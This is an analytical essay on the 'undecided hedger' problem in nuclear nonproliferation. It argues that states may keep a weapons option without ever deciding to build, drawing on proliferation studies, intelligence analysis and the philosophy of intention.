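# The undecided hedger problem in inferring weapons intent

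## Reading weapons intent from the outside

Governments that want to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have to judge what other governments intend, mostly from outside and from activity that also has peaceful uses. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan, the American proposals of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, already dealt with the chance that a state would turn a civilian nuclear program to military ends, as Pilat notes in *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (2014), a Wilson Center workshop report.

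Most recent writers on the subject have Iran in mind. In April 2015 it had some 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which could produce far more enriched uranium than the country needed. Iran relied on foreign help to build and fuel its one power reactor, and Russia was to build and fuel the next ones. The size and pace of the enrichment work therefore made little economic or technical sense, as Bowen and Moran argue in *Living with nuclear hedging* (2015). Iranian officials answered that the program was peaceful, that they planned many more reactors, and that Iran had a legal right to the technology. (Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, which is even harder to explain by civilian need.) The program may have been an energy program that had outgrown its purpose for reasons of national pride, an attempt to gain the ability to build a bomb some day, or an effort already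 under way to build one. Outsiders can't tell which by counting centrifuges, since the same machines would serve in every case.

### What a weapon requires

Every nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can produce this material by enriching uranium or by making plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction, and centrifuges raise that share step by step. Civilian reactor fuel is typically enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons-grade uranium to about 90 percent, according to Global Security Review's *The Return of Nuclear Hedging*. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor, and a reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Whitlark and Mehta point out in *Hedging Our Bets* (2019) that both enrichment and reprocessing can also serve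 civilian energy, and this dual use creates much of the ambiguity about a state's intent.

A country with fissile material still has to build an explosive package around the core that sets off the chain reaction on demand, a step specialists call weaponization. Its armed forces then need a missile or an aircraft to deliver the weapon, trained crews, and command procedures. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Levite and Dalton (2026) treat all of these as necessary to a usable weapon, but observe that analysts mostly measure fissile material because it is a bottleneck and comparatively easy to observe and count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, puts the amount for a first weapon at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

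Studies that neglect this bottleneck can be badly wrong. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, examined a data set by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, who scored states on factors such as nitric acid production, car assembly and experience with research reactors. For 2001, they scored Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later.

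### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and to accept inspection by the IAEA. It does not define manufacturing or acquiring. A member can therefore enrich uranium to a high level, stockpile it and convert it into metal without breaking the treaty, provided that it declares the material and the inspectors can account for it. Levite and Dalton regard this gap as part of the original bargain, because many states would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means of building one in an emergency. The treaty also allows a member to withdraw on national security grounds at ninety days' notice. Participants in a workshop reported by Pilat agreed that the treaty permits a state to keep a weapons option,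 and one of them argued that it would not otherwise have entered into force or won wide acceptance.

A state can break the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it finishes a bomb. Under a test named after William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when diplomats negotiated the treaty, facts indicating that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Building an experimental prototype counts as manufacture under this test, and so does producing components that can only be used in such a device. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), which quotes the test, cites the arms control scholar Josef Goldblat for the view that nobody has challenged it. For work short of a prototype, whether a state has broken the treaty can therefore depend on what it meant to do.

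IAEA inspectors are poorly placed to determine weapons intent. Safeguards check whether a state's declarations of its nuclear material, facilities and activities are correct and complete. Unless the United Nations Security Council gives it wider powers in a particular case, the agency has no routine mandate to investigate weaponization, delivery vehicles or military preparations, and Levite and Dalton conclude that it cannot directly attest to the existence of a weapons program. Its reports can even help a state that wants others to know how close it is to a weapon, because they confirm that its growing stockpile is real. In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) argues that the emphasis on intent is a mistake. In his view, the IAEA attaches importance to something its investigators do not and cannot assess, so debates about enforcement become unresolvable arguments over ambiguous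 activities, and decisive action becomes less likely.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

A state can lawfully come close to having a nuclear weapon, so analysts need terms for the positions short of that. *Nuclear latency* is the technical ability to make nuclear weapons that a state gains through civilian or other work, without planning to create a weapons option. *Nuclear hedging* means deliberately keeping the option to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly while holding back from building them.

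The standard definition of hedging comes from *Never Say Never Again*, a 2002 article by Ariel Levite, later a senior official of Israel's atomic energy commission. It describes hedging as a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" for acquiring nuclear weapons relatively rapidly. The option has to rest on the state's own technical capacity, and producing a weapon may take from several weeks to a few years. Bowen and Moran, who quote the definition, shorten it to "latency with intent". The intent is to have the option, or to seem to have it, so a bluffing state can qualify. A state can also meet the definition whether or not it has decided if it would ever use the option.

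The *nuclear threshold* is the most advanced form of hedging. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that has what it needs to produce a first nuclear device about three to six months after deciding to build one. They place the threshold on a continuum from general technical capacity to a finished arsenal and give rough times for each position.

| Position | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
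|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity with no orientation toward weapons | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberately created option that the state can reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | A program for fissile material, basic weaponization and possible delivery vehicles | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Finished but separate components for a crude first weapon, and improvised means of delivery | Weeks |
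| Weapons almost ready | Cores and explosive packages, stored apart and not fitted to delivery vehicles | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on delivery vehicles | Ready now |

In the original diagram, one arrow marks increasing capability and another marks increasing intent, which suggests that a state nearer to the bomb also wants it more. Levite and Dalton qualify this in the text of the study. They compare a hedging state to a mountaineer who has reached the first cliffs and can rest there, climb on or go home, and they say such a state has neither committed itself to the bomb nor decided against it. Even at the threshold, they write, a state may stay where it is indefinitely or retreat. Their example of a long wait is India, which exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and probably did not decide to manufacture weapons until the late 1980s or early 1990s.

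Other authors define latency differently. Whitlark and Mehta say a state has latency if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, whatever it plans to do with it. They count 32 such states since the nuclear age began. Ten are or were nuclear-armed, another seventeen had a weapons program, and the other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) only ever had an energy program. By their count, most states with the capability had some interest in weapons at some point, but most of those never built a bomb.

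Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills, insists that it measures capability and not intent, and calls Iran both highly latent and a hedger. Several participants in Pilat's workshop instead spoke of latency as a strategy a state might choose, which in the terms above is hedging. In *How Nations Go Nuclear*, Shellenberger interviews the political scientist Vipin Narang, who lists hedging among the strategies of nuclear proliferation, alongside sprinting for a weapon and building one in secret. Narang divides hedging into technical, insurance and hard hedging. Christopher Ford, a former US official, calls latency a "somewhat slippery" concept in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), and these differing uses of the term give him some reason to.

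### Indicators and the assumption behind them

An intent indicator is an observable fact that analysts take as evidence of a program's purpose. The most familiar is probably surplus enrichment, which was the concern with Iran in 2015. Uranium metal is another, because weapon cores are normally made of metal and nuclear energy today has little use for it. Levite and Dalton count converting uranium to metal and casting it, along with enrichment above 20 percent, among the few technical steps that point at all clearly toward weapons.

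Secrecy also counts against a state. Iran had not declared its facilities at Natanz and Arak when they came to light in 2002, and it later refused inspectors access to parts of the Parchin military site. US officials have named unmarked nuclear facilities as a warning sign, according to the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It*. But a hedger also has reason to be secretive, because it wants to protect its option from sabotage or bombing. Levite and Dalton expect any threshold strategy to include covert plans for that purpose.

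Military involvement is open to a similar reply. Brazil's navy has long run that country's fuel-cycle program, with nuclear propulsion as a stated aim, and a participant in Pilat's workshop denied that a program run by the military is necessarily a military program. The evidence on Iran is much more damaging than the involvement of officers alone. In 2011 the IAEA gave details of research relevant to weaponization at military-related sites there, coordinated by the Ministry of Defence, and Bowen and Moran judge that Iran never adequately answered the agency's concerns.

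Outsiders can also look to leaders' remarks, but these can be ambiguous. In a television interview in February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, compared a nuclear weapon to a car and said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, adding that each served its own purpose. An outsider could take this as a boast, a threat or a plain account of progress, but on any of these readings Salehi did not announce that Iran would assemble the car. Leaders also have motives to mislead foreigners and, Levite and Dalton add, to mislead in their own government's formal deliberations.

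Many of the activities that a bomb requires have other possible explanations, some of them innocent. Levite (2014) finds these explanations in conventional military work, peaceful nuclear and scientific research, and military uses of nuclear technology other than weapons. An indicator is therefore useful only to the extent that a state that has decided to build a weapon is more likely to show it than a state that has not. If hedgers enrich as much as builders do, surplus enrichment is weak evidence, however alarming it looks. For this reason, analysts try to read indicators in combination.

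Analysts who use indicators also assume, usually without saying so, that the state has decided something and that its decision leaves traces an outsider could in principle find. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, makes this assumption in the foreword to Levite and Dalton's study when he writes that intelligence must establish the status of each piece of a weapon and "decipher the intentions" of the state concerned. Much of the debate over Iran rested on the same assumption. Bowen and Moran complain that the debate often reduced the matter to a choice between acquisition and restraint, as if one or the other had to be Iran's real policy.

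If the assumption holds, a wrong judgment means that analysts missed the traces or misread them. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, believes that misreading has been common. He argues that intelligence estimates and later scholarship attributed weapons intent to states that had little or no desire for the bomb, because analysts did not seriously consider what else might drive work that looked like a weapons program. On his account, these states had another motive that analysts could have found.

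The undecided hedger problem is the objection that many states keep open the option of building weapons without ever having decided whether to build them, either outright or on some stated condition. Neither indicators nor better intelligence can reveal a decision that such a state has not made.

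## What counts as a state's decision to build weapons

The objection is convincing only if there is a definite difference between a state that has decided to build weapons and one that has not, and the word "intent" tends to obscure that difference. An official who says that a government intends to get the bomb may mean that its leaders would like one, that they are keeping the means to make one, that they would make one in certain circumstances, that they have decided to make one, or that the work has started. Outsiders would find different evidence for each of these, and for some they might find none.

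| Meaning of "intent" | Definition | Traces it might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Someone in power would like the state to have the weapon | Remarks, letters, memoirs, often nothing |
| Option kept open | The state deliberately maintains the means to build and has not settled whether to use them | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, trained staff, stockpiles, resistance to agreements that would remove them |
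| Conditional intention | A settled plan to build if a stated condition comes about | A standing order or contingency plan, and a watch on the condition |
| Decision to build | A commitment, by those with authority to make it, to acquire the weapon, which subordinates then act on | Minutes, instructions, money, deadlines |
| Order in progress | Subordinates are doing the work that the decision requires | Weapon components, preparations for a test, changes to missiles or aircraft |

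A leader can want nuclear weapons for decades without deciding to build them, judging every year that the drawbacks are too great. A state can also work on the option to build them without wanting them. Levite and Dalton suggest that some leaders who were averse to nuclear weapons moved toward them so that other states would press them to stop and reward them for stopping. Italy seems to fit this pattern. It drew American attention to the weapon it was developing with France and Germany, gave up the project, and gained a role in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements.

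Physical preparations are the strongest evidence of a decision to build weapons, but even they can mislead. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. South Africa went on to build a handful of weapons. Brazil prepared two shafts for nuclear tests, presumably for a "peaceful" explosion, but never used them and acquired no weapons. An analyst who had seen only the digging would have had trouble telling which country would go on to build weapons.

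### Intention as commitment

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* distinguishes intending from wanting by treating an intention as part of a partial plan of action. People make such plans because they may not have time to deliberate when they need to act, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A strong desire alone can't serve these purposes, because someone who only wants to spend the summer in Lisbon is still deciding whether to go. Once she intends to go, she starts working out how and turns down invitations that clash with the trip.

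A workable test of whether a government has decided to build a weapon is what its officials argue about. Before the decision, they argue about whether the state should have the weapon. Afterwards they argue about designs, sites and dates, and anyone who wants to reopen the earlier argument needs a special reason. If someone in authority must still approve building the weapon, the state has only an option to build it. Levite and Dalton seem to have something similar in mind when they write that a threshold state plans to turn its capabilities into weapons "upon further decision".

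The test is hard to apply from outside because governments that have decided to build weapons and governments that only want to keep the option will both reject agreements that would close their enrichment plants.

Working hard toward a result doesn't prove an intention to reach it. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman rejects the "Simple View" that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. His counterexample is someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that only one target can be hit, and tries for both to improve the odds. If the player hits the left-hand target, the hit is intentional. But a player who intended that hit must equally have intended to hit the other target, and it would be irrational to intend both hits while knowing that they can't both happen. Bratman concludes that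 the player intended neither.

A government may press an ally for a firmer security guarantee while its laboratories work toward a bomb, knowing that it will end up with one or the other. The laboratory work is purposeful and perhaps well funded, but the government still has no plan to own a bomb.

The government intends to keep both possibilities open. The philosopher Luca Ferrero (2016) examines plans of this sort in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, in which an agent keeps two goals that it cannot finally combine and waits for better information before choosing. An undecided hedger therefore has a firm intention to keep the option of building a bomb, but has not formed an intention about whether to build one. Evidence that it intends to keep the option is easy to mistake for evidence that it intends to build the bomb.

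### Conditional intentions

A conditional intention, such as a plan to build a weapon if an ally withdraws its protection, is hard to classify as either an option or a decision. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, observes that people who say they will do something rarely mean that they will do it no matter what. Similarly, a government that has decided to build a bomb would presumably stop if its enemy disarmed or its finances collapsed. If every intention has such conditions, a decision to build may look like just another conditional intention.

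One way to tell whether a government has decided to build weapons or would build them only under some condition is to ask whether it treats the condition as an open question. If it does, it won't act until it finds out whether the condition holds, and it has to keep watch in the meantime. A government that will build if its ally leaves, for example, is waiting to see what the ally does. A government that has decided to build has told its engineers to start, without waiting to confirm that its enemy has not disarmed. Philosophers dispute whether this difference separates conditional intentions from other intentions or separates two kinds of conditional intention. Either way, it is enough to classify governments, because only the government that has decided to build has put anyone to work.

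The kind of condition also matters. Ferrero later distinguishes conditions that bear on whether an act is advisable from those that bear on whether it is feasible. For a state considering the bomb, "if our ally leaves" is the first kind and "if we can obtain the plutonium" is the second. A government that would build as soon as it had the material has already decided, though observers could easily mistake its lack of progress for hesitation.

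A conditional intention also differs from a conditional threat. Saudi leaders have said that their country would match an Iranian bomb, and Levite and Dalton treat these statements as an attempt to deter Iran. Such a threat has to be public to deter anyone, whereas a government may keep a real plan secret. A government can also make the threat without having settled on any plan.

Contract law has a related problem. In American law, a promise implies that the promisor means to keep it, so someone who promises while planning not to perform has lied and may owe punitive damages. It is much less clear how the law should treat someone who means to perform unless some undisclosed condition arises. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that secretly plans to build weapons if its ally leaves has made that sort of promise, although the other members at least know from the withdrawal clause that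 the promise has limits.

### Whose decision it is

Bratman and Ferrero write mainly about individual people rather than states. The definition of a decision to build refers to "those with authority to make it", which is simplest to apply where one ruler holds all the authority. Even there, if the ruler has privately resolved to build but told nobody, the state has not yet decided, because no subordinate can act on the resolve. Foreign governments would certainly still want to know about it.

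A ruler can also decide to build weapons well before the program is able to produce them. According to Levite and Dalton, Iraqi nuclear scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress toward weapons than was technically feasible. In a case like that, the ruler may be fully committed while the laboratories have made little progress, and an outsider who judged by the laboratories would underestimate his commitment.

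A cabinet raises a different problem, because its members' views may not combine into a single collective view. Suppose three ministers agree that the country should build a bomb only if its ally is unreliable and a bomb would make the country safer if it had no reliable ally.

| | The ally is unreliable | A bomb would then make the country safer | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
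| Foreign minister | Yes | No | No |
| Finance minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister votes consistently, but majority voting leads the cabinet to accept both reasons for building the bomb and reject the conclusion that follows from them. A spy who obtained the votes on the reasons would report that the cabinet favors the bomb, and a spy who obtained the final vote would report the opposite. If the cabinet never took the final vote, it would have no settled view to report.

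The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this defect extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on questions linked in this way if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can still be an agent if it organizes itself to keep its judgments coherent, for example by letting the votes on the reasons determine the conclusion. So whether a cabinet has a view about the bomb depends partly on its procedures, which outsiders seldom know in detail.

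Rival agencies can leave a government without a stable preference. An army might rank building the bomb first, keeping a permanent option to build second, and renunciation last. The foreign ministry might prefer the option, then renunciation, then building. The treasury might prefer renunciation, but would rather pay for an arsenal than for an option that costs nearly as much and invites attack. Levite and Dalton presume that the leaders of North Korea in the mid-2000s and Pakistan in 1998 saw a similarly small difference, expecting the costs and risks of waiting at the threshold to be not much lower than those of having weapons. With these rankings, two of the three agencies prefer building to the option, two prefer the option to renunciation, and two prefer renunciation to building. Whichever policy the government follows, a majority would prefer another. Its policy will probably depend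 on inertia or on which question came up first, so it would be a mistake to infer a national purpose from it.

Levite and Dalton warn more generally that the leaders of an apparent weapons program may not be "consistent, decisive, unified, or explicit" about its aims. They also point out that hawks and doves can both support a threshold program, the hawks because it brings the bomb within reach and the doves because the state has chosen not to build it. These factions agree on what the state should do in the near term but not on the program's purpose. An outsider who asks what the program is for is then asking a question that its own sponsors have left open or would answer in opposite ways.

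### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers have terms for the difference between a fact that somebody is hiding and a question that nobody can answer yet. In *What Should We Expect of Intelligence?*, Gregory Treverton, who once ran the process that produces America's National Intelligence Estimates, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, though analysts may not know it. His Cold War examples include whether Moscow had placed missiles in Cuba and how many warheads its SS-18 missile carried. A mystery has no answer yet, because the outcome is contingent. His example is the date of the Soviet collapse, which nobody could have known in advance because it depended on things people had not yet done. Joseph Nye's 1994 article *Peering into the Future* uses "secrets" for what Treverton calls "puzzles", and "secret" is the more usual term when a government is hiding the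 answer.

Secrets can be hard to uncover. American agencies took a decade to find Osama bin Laden, and participants in the decision to raid his compound put the odds that he was there at no better than six in ten. But the question of whether he was there had a definite answer, which the raiders would learn at once.

A decision to build, an order in progress and a conditional plan are all secrets in this sense. So is a private wish, though the only record of it may be in one person's head. If a government is undecided, a well-placed source could report that it has not decided, but no source could report whether it will build, because that question has no answer. Analysts who confuse these two questions will treat their failure to find a decision as a failure to penetrate the regime.

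The wording of a question can badly distort an intelligence assessment. Treverton recalls that before the invasion of Iraq, the question became simply whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and people lost sight of how much threat there was, to whom and over what period. He thinks the shared conviction that the weapons must exist did more harm than the wording, and that the agencies should at least have set out the best case that Iraq had none. Policymakers who ask what a regime's nuclear intention is similarly assume that it has one. For mysteries, Treverton sees a better model in a 1990 American estimate, *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, which laid out four ways the next year might go instead of predicting one.

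Treverton also describes a mistake about a leader's intentions. In 1987 William Odom, the director of the National Security Agency, wrote that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, if carried to their logical conclusion, would destroy Gorbachev politically and bring down the Soviet system. The forecast was remarkably good, but Odom and Robert Gates, then deputy head of the CIA, assumed that a leader knows where his own policy leads. Since Gorbachev did not seem to want this result, they concluded that he could not intend to do what he said he would.

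Robert Jervis also pointed out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders may not know how they themselves will act. A president may sincerely believe that the country would build a bomb if it lost an ally, but then find the bomb too frightening or the public too hostile when the ally goes. Another may rule out a bomb for years, then change course in a week. Even a spy who could read the president's mind would learn only the president's own forecast, which might be wrong. A conditional intention is therefore weaker evidence of what a state will do than of what it has planned.

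The strategist Thomas Schelling described a threat that sounds similar. Weiner (2023) quotes his wording: "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." In Schelling's case, the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands because events may escalate beyond anyone's control. That lack of full control made nuclear threats believable between two countries that could each destroy the other. The leaders Jervis had in mind, by contrast, can be in full control and still unable to predict what they will choose.

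### What Narang's types imply

Vipin Narang's classification of hedgers is the closest that the study of proliferation has come to sorting states by what they have decided. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) describes four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding (building in secret), and "sheltered pursuit", in which a powerful patron tolerates the program. Narang developed the scheme in a 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*. He told MIT News that hedgers are "the ones that don't know if they want it yet", whereas hiders have decided to build weapons and conceal that decision.

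*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of the book, explains how three questions, asked in order, sort the hedgers. The first is whether the state faces an acute security threat, and a state that doesn't should become a technical hedger. The second is whether a threatened state can get a formal guarantee from a great power, in which case it should become an insurance hedger. If it can't, the third is whether there is a domestic consensus for nuclear weapons. Without that consensus, the state should become a hard hedger, and with it, Narang expects the state to pursue the weapon. The signs in the table below come from Shellenberger's summary of the earlier article, and the last column applies the definitions above.

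| Type | Narang's formula | Signs | Which "intent" it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never" | Civilian nuclear power, no weaponization work, talk of a weapon only at the political fringe | An option, if anyone is keeping it on purpose |
| Insurance | "explicitly not now, but explicitly in the future if X happens" | Potential to make weapons-grade material, limited weaponization work, periodic talk of a weapon | An option, and possibly a conditional intention |
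| Hard | "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" | Ability to make weapons-grade material, weaponization work, mainstream talk of a weapon | An option, and a wish in part of the government |

Narang gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of technical hedgers. It is unclear whether a state of this type has any relevant intention at all. It may hold the technology for its own sake, in which case it has latency but is not a hedger in the sense used here.

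Insurance hedging is the hardest type to classify. Its formula reads like a conditional intention, and a government that has settled on building if X happens is not an undecided hedger. But Shaw describes insurance hedging as taking steps to shorten the time needed to build a weapon if the state's security changed, and a government can do that while putting off the decision to build. Narang's leading case is Japan, and he raises the possibility that a lack of domestic consensus restrains it, as well as the American guarantee. A state whose politicians would still need persuading after X happened has made a conditional threat, perhaps sincerely, but has not settled on a plan to carry it out.

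Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland in Narang's account, show the most alarming signs of the three types, but they are also the clearest cases of indecision. On his theory, only a lack of domestic consensus keeps them from pursuing the bomb. They don't have even a conditional intention to build, because "build if the country agrees to build" leaves the whole decision for later.

MIT News reports that Narang's model, which uses technical capabilities, domestic politics and strategic circumstances, correctly predicts the category in over 85 percent of historical cases. This is impressive, and it suggests that indecision has causes an outsider can study. But the model was tested on past cases, where archives and outcomes can help show what a state was doing. Even when it predicts the category correctly, it may not show whether an insurance hedger has a plan.

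### Three invented states

Astria's cabinet has signed an order that tells its scientists to start building a weapon on the day its ally withdraws its troops, and has sealed the order in a safe. Astria has a conditional intention, so it is not an undecided hedger, and a spy could photograph the secret order. If the order instead told the cabinet to meet and consider a weapon when the troops left, Astria would have only an option. A vague condition such as "if the alliance fails" has nearly the same effect, because somebody will have to decide whether the alliance has failed. The prime minister who eventually opens the safe may also refuse to go ahead.

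In Belmark the president signs the budget for an enrichment plant every year, to have the means at hand, and refuses to discuss what the plant might be for. No official can start on a weapon without the president's approval, which the president has never given. Belmark is therefore an undecided hedger, whatever the president's reasons for silence. Belmark is no longer undecided if officials have taken the silence for consent and are making weapon components, and the president knows this and keeps signing. Levite and Dalton allow that the choices leading to the threshold need not be formal or explicit, and the same should be true of the choice to cross it. If the president has secretly resolved to build and is waiting for the right moment to say so, the definition still counts Belmark as undecided until the president tells someone. This is a drawback of defining a state's decision by what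 subordinates can act on, but the alternative would be to count one person's unspoken thoughts as national policy.

Corland's scientists have begun experiments on weapon design without orders. Levite and Dalton expect this near the threshold, where technical staff may go beyond their authorized work without officials' knowledge. Inspectors later found unauthorized experiments of a less advanced kind in South Korea. The scientists have intentions, but they lack the authority to commit the state, so Corland has made no decision. Its leaders' response when they find out is better evidence of their policy than the experiments are. Stopping the work would show some restraint, while funding it would mean they had at least adopted the option as their own. An inspector who judged the three countries by physical evidence alone would probably worry most about Corland and might overlook Astria, the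 only one with a settled plan to build.

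## The argument that there may be no hidden intent to find

The undecided hedger problem is an argument with four premises and a two-part conclusion:

1. Analysts use intent indicators to find out whether a state has decided to build a weapon.
2. A state can build up the ability to make a weapon without deciding to make one.
3. Many hedging states have done so.
4. An undecided hedger shows much the same indicators as a hidden decider, which has decided to build and conceals it.
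5. So the indicators cannot separate the two, and if a state is undecided, better spying will find no decision, because there is none.

Indicators may fail to reveal intent because an undecided state looks the same from outside as one that has secretly decided to build weapons. Spying fails for a different reason. An undecided government has made no decision for a spy to report, and this would be true even if the two kinds of state looked different. The argument does not identify which states are undecided, so a government accused of hiding a weapons program can't clear itself by citing the argument.

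Sherman Kent made the point about spying as early as 1964 in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an article for his fellow intelligence officers that drew much the same distinction as the one between secrets and mysteries. He wrote that nobody knew how many Blinder bombers the Soviet Union would have in five years, because that was a matter "upon which no human decision has been taken". Kent thought Soviet leaders might have agreed to go without a plan for another six or eighteen months.

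### Whether indicators are about decisions

An analyst could reject premise 1 by arguing that indicators are meant to give warning, and that a warning can be good even if nobody has decided anything. A Washington Institute monograph on nuclear breakout describes certain ambiguous activities, such as moving highly enriched uranium to sites outside inspection, as "leading indicators of likely intent to proliferate". Economists use leading indicators this way, since a fall in machinery orders may precede a recession that nobody decided to cause.

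Forecasting is a legitimate use of indicators, but it requires different knowledge. An analyst has to know how often the states that showed an indicator went on to build weapons. Levite and Dalton list 21 states that explored nuclear weapons and never acquired them. Nine others have the weapons, counting Israel, and South Africa built some and gave them up. By that rough count, about a third of the explorers became builders, so knowing only that a state is exploring weapons would support a forecast well below even odds. The count includes states as different as Norway and Iraq, and a careful forecaster would want to compare states that had gone equally far toward a weapon.

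The phrase "likely intent" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a state probably has the intent now, or it can be a forecast that the state will probably form one. Premise 1 is false of analysts who consistently mean the forecast, but true of those who start with the forecast and then make claims about what the government has already decided. The two meanings are easy to confuse when the same evidence, such as centrifuges, is used to support both.

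### Why a government might wait

Premise 2 can seem implausible because a program that runs for decades, occupies a country's best engineers and brings sanctions on its economy looks like the work of a government that knows what it wants. If a government gained nothing by waiting to decide, it would be reasonable to infer from such a program that it had already decided.

Levite and Dalton have collected reasons for waiting from the historical cases, and they expect a leader to have several at once and to change them over time. One is flexibility. A government at the threshold doesn't have to decide far in advance whether or when to build, and it can retreat without losing face. Taiwanese officials said explicitly in the 1970s and 1980s that they were aiming for the threshold. Another reason is legitimacy, since neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the later Treaty on the Prohibition of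 Nuclear Weapons bans a threshold capability. The Tlatelolco Treaty, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, even allows peaceful explosions of devices similar to those in weapons. Waiting also reassures allies abroad and both hawks and doves at home.

A state may put off deciding whether to build nuclear weapons because the possibility gives it leverage, mainly over its allies. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of American protection. According to War on the Rocks, most allies that doubt Washington don't end up arming, and raise the possibility in the hope of a firmer commitment. Deciding to build would undermine this leverage, because other states are unlikely to make concessions without a credible promise to stop.

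Being at the threshold may also deter enemies. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that "if you are really smart, you don't need to develop a weapon". He thought the capability alone was the best deterrent. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* names three ways this could work. The state can threaten to build a weapon if provoked, threaten to attack later with weapons it would build after a war began, or leave its enemy in doubt about whether it already has one. Levite and Dalton add a more aggressive use, in which a state at the threshold sponsors or carries out small attacks and relies on its nuclear option to discourage heavy retaliation. They see signs of this in Iran's conduct.

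Analysts disagree about how well any of this works. Ford judged in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a weapon had at least somewhat deterred President Biden. Israel and the United States nevertheless bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and attacked more broadly from February 2026. Levite and Dalton think leaders in Tehran could reasonably conclude that stopping short of the bomb had left them exposed. But a sensible choice can still turn out badly, and premise 2 requires only that a government could sensibly choose to wait.

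A hypothetical example shows how waiting can be better than either building a weapon or renouncing one. A government thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it will face a severe threat. Building now has a payoff of 100 if the threat comes and −40 if it does not, because of sanctions and frightened neighbors. Renouncing weapons has a payoff of −50 if the threat comes and 0 otherwise. Hedging takes 3 off the payoff whether or not the threat comes, but it lets the government build late. Building late is worth 80 if the threat comes, because a rushed weapon is less useful than one the government already has.

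| Policy now | If the threat comes (0.2) | If it doesn't (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −40 | −12 |
| Renounce | −50 | 0 | −10 |
| Hedge, and build if the threat comes | 80 − 3 = 77 | −3 | +13 |

Hedging is easily the best choice in the example, because it avoids most of the harm of an unneeded weapon and most of the harm of having none. Levite and Dalton warn that a threshold capability is expensive to keep up, since facilities, staff and knowledge all deteriorate, and that it may attract sabotage or air strikes. But the burden of hedging, set at 3 in the example, could rise to almost 26 before renouncing became the better choice. The government also doesn't need to be confident of finishing a weapon in time. With the burden at 3, hedging would still be slightly better than renouncing if the government could finish the late weapon in only one crisis out of eight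 and suffered the loss of 50 in the other seven.

The probability of the threat matters more. With these payoffs, hedging is the best policy for any probability between about 2 and 62 percent. Below that range the government should renounce weapons, and above it the government should build them at once.

### Whether waiting hides a conditional plan

This defense of premise 2 may imply that the government has an intention after all. The government in the example can already see that when the threat comes, a late weapon will be worth 80 and doing nothing will mean a loss of 50. If it has noticed this and decided to build in that case, it has a conditional intention, which a spy could discover. A critic could say that waiting is rational only for a government that has worked out what it is waiting for, and that such a government is not undecided.

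The critic is right about this example, but the example assumes that the government knows today what a late weapon would be worth, and real governments mostly don't. Suppose the late weapon will turn out to be worth either 80 or −100, with equal chances, depending on whether the enemy would discover the work and strike first. The government will learn which only when the threat comes. If it commits now to building the weapon if the threat comes, its expected value is −5. If it makes no plan and waits, building in the good case and accepting the loss of 50 in the bad one, its expected value is 0. Both are better than building now or renouncing, but the conditional plan is worse than no plan because it ignores what the government will learn later.

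The critic can answer that this government merely has a more detailed conditional intention, to build if the threat comes and the enemy seems unlikely to strike. That is true if officials have agreed on those conditions. But the decision may also depend on many other considerations, such as the attitude of allies, the state of the economy and the mood of parliament, which someone will have to judge at the time. A government that adds them all to its plan intends only to build if building then seems best, which commits it to nothing more than considering the question later.

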